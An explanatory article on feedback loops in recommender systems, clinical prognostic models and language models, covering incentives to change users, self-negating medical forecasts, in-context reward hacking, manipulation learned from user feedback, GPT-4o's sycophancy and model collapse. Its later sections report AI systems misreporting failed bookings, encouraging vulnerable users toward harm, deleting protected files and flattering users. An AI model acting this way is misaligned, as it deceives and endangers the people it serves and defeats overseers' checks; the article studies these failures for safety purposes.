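A taste that takes years to form will barely show in a ten-day study, and may not show in a six-month one. Stray and colleagues suspect that the effect they measured had settled, because earlier work suggests that users take about three months to respond to a change in a platform. That may be right for habits such as time spent online, but it is less convincing for political identity.

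Small experiments also leave out most of the feedback loop. If 9,386 people get a different feed, the platform still trains its ranking almost entirely on data from everyone else, and people who write posts have no reason to change what they write. If a platform adopted a ranking for everyone, they would notice which posts did well and write more like them. Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the effect on polarization. It could also reduce the effect, for instance if people learned to make hostile posts look friendly to the ranking software.

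Experiments that recruit volunteers are also little help in studying who joins or leaves a platform. Of the 17,095 people who installed Stray and colleagues' extension, only the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and answered a survey are in the final sample. The researchers found no sign that dropouts differed between rankings, so the comparison between groups is sound. But this design couldn't detect a change in the set of users caused by a ranking that drove certain people off a platform over several years.

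### When changing the users improves the score

The changes in users described so far have been side effects, but a system might also learn to change its users because doing so raises its score. Suppose engineers score a recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes when a learning algorithm will find the second way.

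"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" defines an incentive for some behaviour as present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score, and absent otherwise. For instance, a recommender has no incentive to drive away any type of user if all types are equally predictable. An incentive that is present is hidden if the training procedure gives the learner no means to discover it, and revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance.

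These conditions are hard to check in a realistic system. If a recommender doesn't drive users away, the incentive to do so may be hidden, or the recommender may be too small or too poorly trained to learn how. Krueger and colleagues therefore built problems so simple that any learner would act on the incentive if it were revealed. They call these unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on individual pieces of code.

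### A worse prediction that pays off later

In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers, A and B, in each round. Both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for B makes A exactly 0 in the next round.

The learner's loss is the squared error. B has a variance of 1, so predicting 0 for it gives an average loss of 1, and predicting slightly more than 0.5 gives about 1.25. If A also has a variance of 1, the worse prediction for B adds about 0.25 to the loss now and reduces it by 1 in the next round. A learner that always predicts 0 for both numbers has an average loss of 2 per round, while one that keeps predicting just over 0.5 for B has an average loss of about 1.25.

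In the convergence theory's terms, predicting 0 is performatively stable, and predicting just over 0.5 gives close to the lowest possible performative risk. Krueger and colleagues count predicting just over 0.5 as failing the test, because the designers wanted good predictions and the learner made its task easier instead.

Ordinary training passes the test because the incentive to influence the next round, though present, stays hidden. Training adjusts the predictions to reduce the loss in the current round, when the previous prediction has already determined whether A is random. Within that round, the only way to lower the loss on B is to move the prediction towards 0.

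Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second process that selects among learners while they train. They used population-based training, which runs many learners at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happens to have predicted more than 0.5 for B now faces an easier A, so it scores well and the method copies it. With large populations, learners often failed the test, even though the loss function had not changed.

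In the other test, the learner chooses whether to cooperate or defect in each round. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round, so a learner that always cooperates scores half a point more per round than one that always defects. The researchers counted only the current round's reward in training, which should lead to constant defection. Ordinary training again produced the intended behavior, but population-based training with large populations and short intervals often produced cooperation.

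One reason is that the outer loop scores learners over a longer period than the inner training does. That can't be the whole explanation, because cooperation survived even when the outer loop selected learners after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperators because a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, and is now collecting the reward for that. A learner that switches to defecting gains half a point once, then scores half a point less than the cooperators in every later round, so selection tends to remove it.

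This correlation can cause a failure even without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a running estimate of how good each action is. Most of the learner's cooperative moves follow cooperative moves, and most of its defections follow defections, so the two estimates can end up about equal even though defecting always gives a higher reward in the current round. In 10 of 30 runs with starting conditions that the researchers chose to produce this result, the learner kept cooperating most of the time. Without those conditions, it always learned to defect.

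### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues address this by training several learners in separate copies of the environment and moving each learner to a different copy after every round. If a learner makes the next round easier, another learner benefits, so selection no longer favours the behaviour. In both unit tests, this reduced the behaviour nearly to its level under ordinary training, except when a small population underwent very frequent selection. Ten learners with selection after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

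The researchers also tried the remedy on a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each time the site showed a type of user an article at the top, that type became slightly more interested in similar articles. Users whose interests matched the top article also visited more often. The researchers scored the recommender on how accurately it predicted which article a user would choose.

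Population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner than ordinary training. It also changed the mix of users faster, and changed their interests both faster and more overall. Among recommenders with less than 60% accuracy, those from population-based training caused less change than the others, so only fairly accurate recommenders seemed to make use of the incentive.

On the news site, rotation made ordinary training less effective and did little to reduce the changes in users under population-based training. In the unit tests every copy of the environment worked the same way, but the copies of the news site grew different as their users changed, so a recommender that suited one copy might not suit the next.

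Krueger and colleagues designed their simulated site so that recommendations change users' interests and loyalty, so the experiment isn't evidence that this happens in reality. It shows that, if recommendations do have these effects, the training procedure can determine how large the effects become.

On a real platform, the incentive to change users may also be weak or absent. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Removing most hostile posts had no measurable effect on engagement, and in Stray and colleagues' experiment the new rankings slightly increased the time people spent on X. These results give little reason to think that a system scored on engagement would gain by making its users more hostile to each other. They don't rule out an incentive to change users, because the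 gain in engagement might take years to appear, and other changes, such as a stronger habit of checking the feed, could be worth more to a platform.

### What a test without the loop leaves out

When engineers test a recommender on stored clicks, its recommendations can't change the people in the data, so the incentive to change them is absent from the test, even if it will be present after deployment. In the unit test, if a tester kept number A random whatever the learner predicted, the tester would see only that its prediction for B was somewhat poor. The tester could not find out that this poor prediction lowers the loss once the learner's predictions can affect A.

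A test with the loop can also mislead if it leaves out part of the training procedure. A learning algorithm that passes on its own may fail when someone adds an outer loop, and the outer loop needn't be software. Suppose a company trains each version of its recommender to predict single clicks, then keeps whichever version held users' attention best over a month. The company's staff are now selecting for long-term effects on users, even though nobody has changed the loss. (Comparing versions on separate groups of users is also less reliable when the groups influence each other.)

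### Which preferences should count?

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues trained a model of users on past interactions and used it to predict how a recommender would shift users' preferences before it was deployed. They then penalised recommenders for causing shifts that differed from those they treated as safe, such as the shifts that would have happened without the system. In simulations, the penalised recommenders avoided manipulating users and still generated engagement.

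Real users would be harder to model than simulated ones. In a simulation, the researchers know each user's true preferences and can check their estimates, but a platform has only clicks, which depend on both what users prefer and what they were shown. If past rankings varied little, the platform's records may also fit many different accounts of how users respond to rankings.

Even perfect estimates would not settle which changes are bad. Suppose someone would rate celebrity gossip 2 out of 10 today, but would rate it 8 after a year of seeing it in their feed. The feed is poor by their present preferences but good by their later ones. A system trained on the later ratings is rewarded for having changed the person. Judging everything by the original preferences avoids this, but it also counts against a music service that gradually teaches someone to enjoy jazz.

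In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues examined this problem for AI systems in general, including those whose reward comes from people's judgments. They compared eight definitions of what a system should aim for when it can influence the preferences people use to judge it. Every definition either permitted influence that people might not want or was so cautious that it ruled out useful behaviour.

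Krueger and colleagues prefer to remove a system's incentive to change users' preferences, which they distinguish from rewarding it for keeping those preferences the same. People should be able to change their minds in response to good evidence or arguments, and a system rewarded for preventing change might withhold that evidence or those arguments.

### Short-sighted training and its limits

One way to remove the incentive to change users is myopic training, which rewards a recommender only for the next click. Changing users can improve only later scores, so a system that learns only from immediate results should gain nothing from it. This argument is sound but limited, and systems with ordinary training behaved this way in both unit tests.

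But the researchers had set the algorithm in the cooperation test to be myopic too, ignoring every later reward, and it still learned to cooperate under an outer loop, and sometimes under Q-learning without one. An engineer therefore can't rely on that setting alone and has to check how the whole procedure behaves, including any later selection among trained models.

Myopic training also doesn't prevent accidental changes. Chaney and colleagues' recommenders made users more alike even though the recommenders had no incentive to, and ordinary training also changed users' interests on the simulated news site, but more slowly. A recommender that always shows people what they are most likely to click on next could narrow their interests over several years without learning that narrow interests are easier to predict.

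A score based on the next click also leaves out long-term effects that users would welcome. A difficult lesson may serve a language learner better than an entertaining video, but the benefit comes months later. To favour the lesson, a platform would have to reward its recommender for users' long-term outcomes, which would again give it an incentive to change them.

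## Why can a medical prediction model look worse for working well?

A prognostic model forecasts a patient's outcome, such as whether they will die in intensive care. Hospitals often deploy these models so that doctors can prevent a predicted harm, which makes the forecasts self-negating by design. If the doctors succeed, the records contain a warning followed by no harm, just as they would after a false alarm.

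Suppose a model flags 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without treatment, 100 of the flagged patients and 20 of the other 800 would deteriorate. The model's precision, the share of flagged patients who have the predicted outcome, would be 50%. The table compares this case with one in which doctors treat every flagged patient.

| | No treatment | Treatment prevents 60% of cases | Treatment prevents 95% of cases |
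|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 100 | 40 | 5 |
| Precision | 50% | 20% | 2.5% |
| Share of all cases that the model flagged | 83% | 67% | 20% |
| All patients who deteriorate | 120 | 60 | 25 |

The model flags the same people in every column. With the best treatment, flagged patients deteriorate no more often than the rest (2.5% in both). The flags therefore appear worthless, even though they helped doctors prevent 95 of the 120 cases.

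The middle column could also describe a poor model that everyone ignored. If only 40 of the 200 flagged patients had been at risk and nobody treated them, the hospital would have recorded the same figures. It should keep a model that works well and replace a poor one, but it can't use a log of forecasts and outcomes to tell which one it has.

*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) states the general rule that the more a model and the treatment that follows it improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns when patients with sepsis are likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone. If these prevent the low blood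 pressure, the model appears to have overestimated the risk, and doctors may lose trust in it and stop using it.

### Retraining on prevented outcomes

A hospital that sees precision fall from 50% to 20% may retrain the model. In the example, the new model would forecast a 20% risk for the flagged group. If the hospital treats only patients whose risk is above 30%, doctors would stop treating this group, and half of it would deteriorate, as happened before treatment. The 20% forecast was correct for treated patients, but the hospital used it to decide whether to treat them. The forecasts would alternate, as they did for the school that gave tutors to students above a cut-off.

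In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues trace the error to the interventions that the old score prompted, which changed outcomes. Replacing the old score with a new one removes that effect, so the new forecasts are miscalibrated.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the problem with data on 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. (*Annals of Internal Medicine* published a version of this preprint in 2023.) In one experiment, they divided several years of intensive-care admissions into ten periods. They trained a model on one period to predict death, simulated using it in the next, and retrained it at the end of each period. To represent successful treatment, they changed the recorded outcome to survival for some of the patients whose deaths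 the model had correctly predicted. After every update, they set the model's cut-off so that it would flag 90% of deaths.

The researchers measured the model's AUC, which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. When 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, the AUC after one retraining was 0.74, compared with 0.82 without feedback. The model correctly left 27% of survivors unflagged instead of 44%, which would mean 730 false alarms per 1,000 survivors instead of 560. Most of the decline came in the first one or two rounds of retraining.

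Prevented deaths may not account for all of this decline, which is large for so few changed records. Vaid and colleagues also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly predicted would survive, to represent patients whom doctors neglected because of a low score. If one patient in ten died, this would change about four records per 1,000 patients, roughly as many as the prevented deaths would. However, they report that retraining impaired models even with little or no neglect. They also evaluated the model against the changed outcomes, which could explain part of the measured decline.

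Using one model can also affect another before it is deployed. In a second experiment, Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that used a model to predict kidney injury and later built another to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the later model's training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney warnings prevented harm, 185 of those 404 patients survived. The death model's AUC was then 0.83 instead of 0.86, and it correctly left 54% of survivors unflagged instead of 63%.

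The researchers tried two remedies, and neither fully restored performance. They added a feature recording whether doctors had acted on an earlier prediction, but models tended to rely on it too heavily. They also tried training without the patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction, but this removed many of the high-risk cases a model needs to learn from. Models that diagnose an existing condition avoid the problem, because later treatment can't change whether the patient had the condition at the time of diagnosis.

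### When a poor forecast leads to less treatment

The feedback reverses if doctors do less for patients with poor forecasts. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get the machine and dies. After more such cases, retraining lowers the forecast for such patients to 0%. ECMO may have improved enough by then to save them, but the hospital would have no data to show it.

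*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates this kind of loop using about 31,000 intensive-care stays, roughly 10% of which ended in death. In its worst case, every patient wrongly predicted to die receives palliative care instead of treatment, and dies. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die anyway, and the model flags 80 of them along with 180 of the 900 who would have lived. In a test, its precision, the share of flagged patients who die, would be 31%. After deployment, all 260 flagged patients die, including the 180 who would have lived, so its precision is 100%.

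The researchers then retrained models on records altered in this way and tested them on unaltered ones. The false-positive rate, the share of true survivors that the model flags, started at 20% and rose with each update. The model's AUC stayed about level, because retraining moved the cut-off but hardly changed how the model ranked patients. In another comparison, a model trained on the first two years of data and never updated did better than one retrained every year with feedback, but worse than one retrained on unaltered data.

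The false-positive rate rose more slowly when simulated doctors followed the model only some of the time. Removing every flagged patient from the new data worked best of the three remedies that Adam and colleagues tried. Their later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), points out that hospitals can't detect this loop in a silent trial, where a model runs on current patients but doctors don't see its forecasts.

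Harm can also go unnoticed without any retraining. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only patients with better forecasts, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefit most.

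As an invented example, suppose 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 500 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second survive for six months. Without it, the slow group's survival stays at 60%, while the fast group's falls to 20%. Under the new policy, 100 fewer patients survive for six months, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects.

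A change in AUC can still be informative if the hospital knows whom it treated before. When the new policy changes treatment for only one of two groups, the change in AUC shows whether that group did better or worse:

| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a good forecast | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat patients with a good forecast | Benefit | Harm |
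| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a poor forecast | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat patients with a poor forecast | Harm | Benefit |

The first example, of patients who deteriorated, belongs in the last row of the table. When treatment prevented 60% of cases, the AUC of the model's flags fell from 0.86 to 0.75, although patients benefited. The table applies when the model divides patients into two groups, doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Few hospitals meet all these conditions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using the table only to judge past deployments that lacked a proper evaluation.

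### Can a useful model stay calibrated?

In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would have shown a problem, because the model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the old records and remains calibrated after doctors start using it to choose treatments, it hasn't changed the outcome it predicts.

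Before deployment, each group's forecast equalled its outcome rate. If the same forecast still equals the rate afterwards, the rate hasn't changed. So either the group's treatment stayed the same, or changing it didn't affect the rate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model isn't useful for treatment decisions.

That conclusion is too strong if treatment itself does harm, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. Suppose the hospital had stopped giving radiotherapy only to patients with slow-growing tumours, whose survival it doesn't improve. Survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, so the model would still be calibrated, but half the patients would have avoided the side effects.

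It also assumes that each forecast corresponds to one kind of patient, but many different patients may have a forecast of 30%. If a new treatment helps some of them and harms others equally, their average risk stays at 30% and the model remains calibrated, although individual outcomes have changed. The model can also remain calibrated if a treatment lowers a group's death rate from 30% to 20% while a new infection raises it back to 30%.

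The result applies only to a model that stays the same. A retrained model can match the new outcome rates regardless of how much good or harm the earlier model did, as happened with the bank's model after defaults doubled. Like the bank's experiment, a calibration check can miss a small effect. Among 200 patients with a forecast of 50%, a treatment that lowered the true rate to 45% might go unnoticed.

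### Predicting outcomes with and without treatment

An ordinary prognostic model estimates a patient's risk under whatever treatment similar patients received in the past. Both van Amsterdam's and Balcarcel's teams instead recommend prediction under intervention, in which the model estimates the outcome separately for each treatment the doctor could choose. For the flagged patients in the first example, it would forecast a 50% risk without treatment and 20% with it. If doctors treat them and 20% deteriorate, the outcome matches the forecast. For fast-growing tumours, it would forecast 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without, so the hospital would know whom to treat.

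These forecasts are hard to estimate. The best source is a large randomised trial that recorded patients' characteristics in detail. With ordinary records, researchers have to correct for how doctors chose whom to treat. One method, inverse probability weighting, gives more weight to patients who received a treatment that was unusual for people like them. If doctors treated 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, each treated severe case counts as 1.25 patients and each treated mild case as 5. After weighting, the treated patients have the same mix of severe and mild cases as the whole population.

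The correction fails if doctors acted on something that isn't in the records, such as how ill a patient looked. It also works only if some patients of each type went untreated. The hospital that gave radiotherapy to everyone had no data on untreated patients, so it could not have learned from its own records that survival would fall to 20%. Balcarcel and colleagues add that the calculations may be too demanding for systems that advise doctors in real time.

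### Trials of the decision policy

A hospital can also test directly whether using a model improves outcomes, and van Amsterdam and colleagues regard a cluster-randomised trial as the best experiment for doing so. Researchers give the model to randomly chosen doctors, wards or hospitals and compare their patients with those treated without it. The trial tests the whole policy, including the cut-off for treatment and whether doctors follow it, so it would detect both the benefit in the first example and the harm in the radiotherapy case. The group without the model would also supply outcomes that its forecasts hadn't influenced.

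Such trials are expensive and can take years. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that the model may be out of date by the time the results appear, because patients and treatments change. A result from one hospital may not apply to another with different patients or habits. If the model is retrained frequently, each update may change who receives treatment, and running a new trial every time is impractical. When a full trial isn't feasible, van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest smaller clinical studies. They also note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring focuses on predictive performance.

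### What doctors did with the forecast

In their 2025 review, Balcarcel and colleagues report that few prognostic models have improved outcomes for intensive-care patients, despite extensive research. They think a major reason is that developers often overlook how treatment affects outcomes. This explanation is plausible, but their examples are hypothetical, and Adam's and Vaid's teams simulated the feedback instead of measuring it in a working hospital.

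The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals have used, shows how hard it is to interpret real results. According to the 2026 review *From Algorithm to Bedside*, an evaluation at one large academic centre found that the model had an AUC of 0.63, missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, and raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that results like these could come from either a poor model or a beneficial one whose alerts prevented the predicted outcome.

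Prevention would have to be remarkably effective to explain the missed cases. Suppose 100 patients would have developed sepsis and the model flagged 80 of them. The 20 it missed would make up two-thirds of the remaining cases only if doctors had prevented sepsis in 70 of the 80 flagged patients. Weak prediction more likely explains most of the result, though successful treatment could have made the model look somewhat worse than it was.

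To settle the question, a hospital would need to know which alerts doctors acted on. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals start recording this immediately. Suppose doctors in the first example treat 120 of the 200 flagged patients but are too busy to reach the other 80, and treatment prevents 60% of cases. About 24 of the treated patients and 40 of the untreated ones deteriorate, so overall precision is 32%. If the hospital has recorded who received treatment, it can see that precision among untreated patients is still 50%, as in the original test.

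This comparison works because chance decided which patients went untreated. If doctors had chosen not to treat the 80 who looked healthiest, perhaps only 20 of them would have deteriorated, and the model would seem less accurate than it was. The hospital would then also need to record the reasons for treatment, or adjust for them. If it doesn't record treatment at all, the hospital can't tell from the overall figure of 32% whether the earlier test was wrong or the treatment worked.

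## How do language models change the data they later meet or learn from?

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its output can affect later data in three ways. During a task, the model's earlier output can become part of its later input, while the model stays the same. Developers can also train the model on users' reactions to its answers, which changes the model. Finally, some of its text ends up on the web, where developers collect it to train newer models.

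### Output that returns during a task

Developers often connect a language model to tools, such as a web browser or a file system, so that it can act and read the results. They call such a system an agent. Suppose an agent runs a company's social media account. Before writing each post, it reads its earlier posts and the responses to them. These form its context, the text a model takes as input. The model's parameters stay fixed, but it can still adapt because the context shows which posts did well.

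Pan and colleagues described a risk in this kind of loop in 2024 and named it in-context reward hacking. ("Reward hacking" means getting a high score in a way that the designers didn't intend.) The agent gets better at its stated goal from step to step while its behaviour becomes less safe, without any training in between. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, define it using two ratings that people could give to everything the agent has done up to step t, R_h for helpfulness and R_s for safety. In-context reward hacking has occurred by step t if

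R_h(t) > R_h(1) and R_s(t) < R_s(1)

In Pan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 revised tweets over several rounds to increase engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. An agent built on GPT-3.5 also tried to delete protected files so it could complete more of its task.

Wan and colleagues repeated the tweet experiment on both models and two newer ones. They counted the runs in which toxicity tended to rise from round to round. If there were no trend, about half the runs would show such a rise. They also gave the models tasks with simulated tools and used GPT-4 to check for unsafe behaviour, such as leaking private data.

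| Model | Tweet runs with rising toxicity | Unsafe behaviour in tool tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85% | 33% |

The upward trend in toxicity was statistically significant for all four models, although 55% is barely more than half. The tool tasks are weaker evidence of a loop, because an agent can also act unsafely at the first step, before it gets any feedback.

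A frozen model can get worse in this way because its mix of inputs changes, as the lender's pool of applicants did. Suppose an agent writes a hostile post 1% of the time when its context contains none, and 30% of the time once it has seen one succeed. Testing single posts from a clean context gives a rate of 1%. In use, every post stays in the context. After 20 posts, there is an 18% chance that at least one was hostile, so if hostile posts always succeed, the next post has on average about a 6% chance of being hostile. After 100 posts, the average chance that the next one is hostile is about 19%.

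Testers could catch this loop before release by running it for many steps and scoring the whole sequence, but the simulated audience has to react as the real one would. In Wan and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 rather than human readers scored how engaging the tweets were, so the agent may have moved towards what a language model expects people to like. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts on X got no more engagement than moderate ones, so an agent with real feedback might have had little to gain from hostility.

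Newer models can still make mistakes when they receive faulty feedback. *COBALT* (2026) describes a coding experiment in which models revised their programs after seeing test results, but some of the tests were wrong. The models couldn't change the tests, so they should have kept programs that were correct. Even the latest models often changed correct programs to satisfy the faulty tests. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it.

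Wan and colleagues' remedy has the model write three to five safety rules for the task before it starts. The model then produces several candidate outputs and combines and rewrites them, but stops if every candidate breaks the rules. With GPT-4, this reduced the share of runs with rising toxicity from 76% to 37%. Simply telling the model to put safety before the task only reduced the share to 70% with GPT-4, but it worked better than the longer procedure with GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5.

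### Training on users' approval

Developers first train a language model on a huge collection of text (pretraining) and then adjust how it behaves (post-training). Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Paid raters have long provided the judgments behind these scores. Users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, are cheaper and more plentiful, but users may reward answers that are bad for them.

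Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what can happen when a language model is trained on user feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, played mostly by another copy of it. The researchers then retrained the original model on the users' positive and negative reactions.

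In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users tended to react badly if the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users talked about wanting to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the model for encouraging them. The model began encouraging them within a few rounds of training.

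Most real users would probably not reward such encouragement, so the researchers also tried a population in which only 2% did. The model learned to encourage those users and give the others appropriate advice. To see why training favours this, suppose the vulnerable 2% approve only of encouragement and everyone else approves only of sensible advice. A model that encourages nobody gets 98% approval, one that encourages everybody gets 2%, and one that tells the groups apart and responds accordingly gets 100%. Rewarding the model over only one or two turns of conversation did not prevent this behaviour, because the approval came immediately.

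Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. Williams and colleagues ran public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and the model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than before training. A benchmark can detect such a model only if its questions contain the cues that mark a user as vulnerable. The researchers recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, which outside testers usually can't do. Even then, a language model used as a judge detected open encouragement of harm but often missed subtler manipulation.

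Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce harmful encouragement, even when it made up 75% of the training mix. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead.

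The study used simulated users, and the researchers decided which of them would reward harmful answers. The results therefore show how training can lead a model to exploit such users, but they don't measure how common these users are. Williams and colleagues argue that even a very small number would be enough to produce this behaviour. That is plausible for a company with millions of users, provided that the model can recognise the ones who reward harmful answers.

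El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar trade-off when they optimised models to win over simulated audiences. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The increase is relative, so it could mean a rise from 1 false post in 100 to about 3, or from 10 to about 29.

### A live experiment with heart reactions

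Meta has tested this kind of training on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model to predict whether a user would attach a heart emoji to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot, which happens for only about 0.1% of replies. They then used its predictions as part of the chatbot's reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

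First they checked the predictor against ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Each version's average predicted score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts when that version went live. A test before deployment can therefore predict users' immediate reactions very well. But the developers hadn't trained any of those ten versions to get hearts, and a predictor may become less reliable once a model has learned to score well on it.

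Han and colleagues then compared three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3. Both versions scored lower on safety than the one with no weight on hearts, and helpfulness fell further as the weight increased. The replies also became more cheerful. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model added lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, which may be why the model learned to add warm goodbyes.

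The live test covered one round of the loop, and Han and colleagues didn't measure what further rounds would do. If Meta trained its next predictor on reactions to the more cheerful chatbot, the new data would contain more cheerful replies and perhaps reactions from users who had come to expect them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

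The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. They included better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes users' reactions probably amplified the problem, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

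Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. The company had also run an A/B test, comparing the reactions and usage of a small group given the new version with those of other users. The group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mostly because of its tone, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

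By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results are good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, consider a trial phase for volunteers, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

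Testers could have caught the flattery before release by, for instance, asking the model for its opinion of a bad business plan. Such a test works on a frozen model because flattery is a way of responding to a prompt. The A/B test was less suitable because it measured users' approval, which the training had been designed to increase. A short test would also have missed slower effects, such as people growing dependent on the chatbot or coming to prefer flattery. These effects would have changed the user reactions that OpenAI later trains on.

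### Models that learn from earlier models

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied an extreme case in which each model learns only from the previous model's output. They fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into 64-token blocks and had the model write the 64 tokens that would follow each block. They fine-tuned the next model on this generated text, which formed a dataset the same size as the original.

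The researchers measured each generation's perplexity on original articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. It rose from about 20 to 28 over the generations. In one run, the ninth model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly, although they also trained those models for ten passes over the data instead of five.

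Shumailov and colleagues call this decline model collapse. It starts with rare content. If a model copies the frequencies in its data perfectly, a word it should produce once in a dataset of a given size has a 37% chance of being absent from that dataset. The next model then can't learn the word, so it is lost for good. For a word expected five times, the chance is 0.7%. Because words can disappear but never return, the models would eventually produce only a single word. That final model is performatively stable, because training on copies of one word produces more copies of it.

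*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that in such simple cases, the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original data. A word that occurred 1,000 times might last for about 1,000 generations. Real models decline faster because they also make errors in learning, which accumulate. Shumailov and colleagues' models also generated text with beam search, which favours the most probable continuations and probably removed rare phrases sooner.

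### What happens if developers keep the old data

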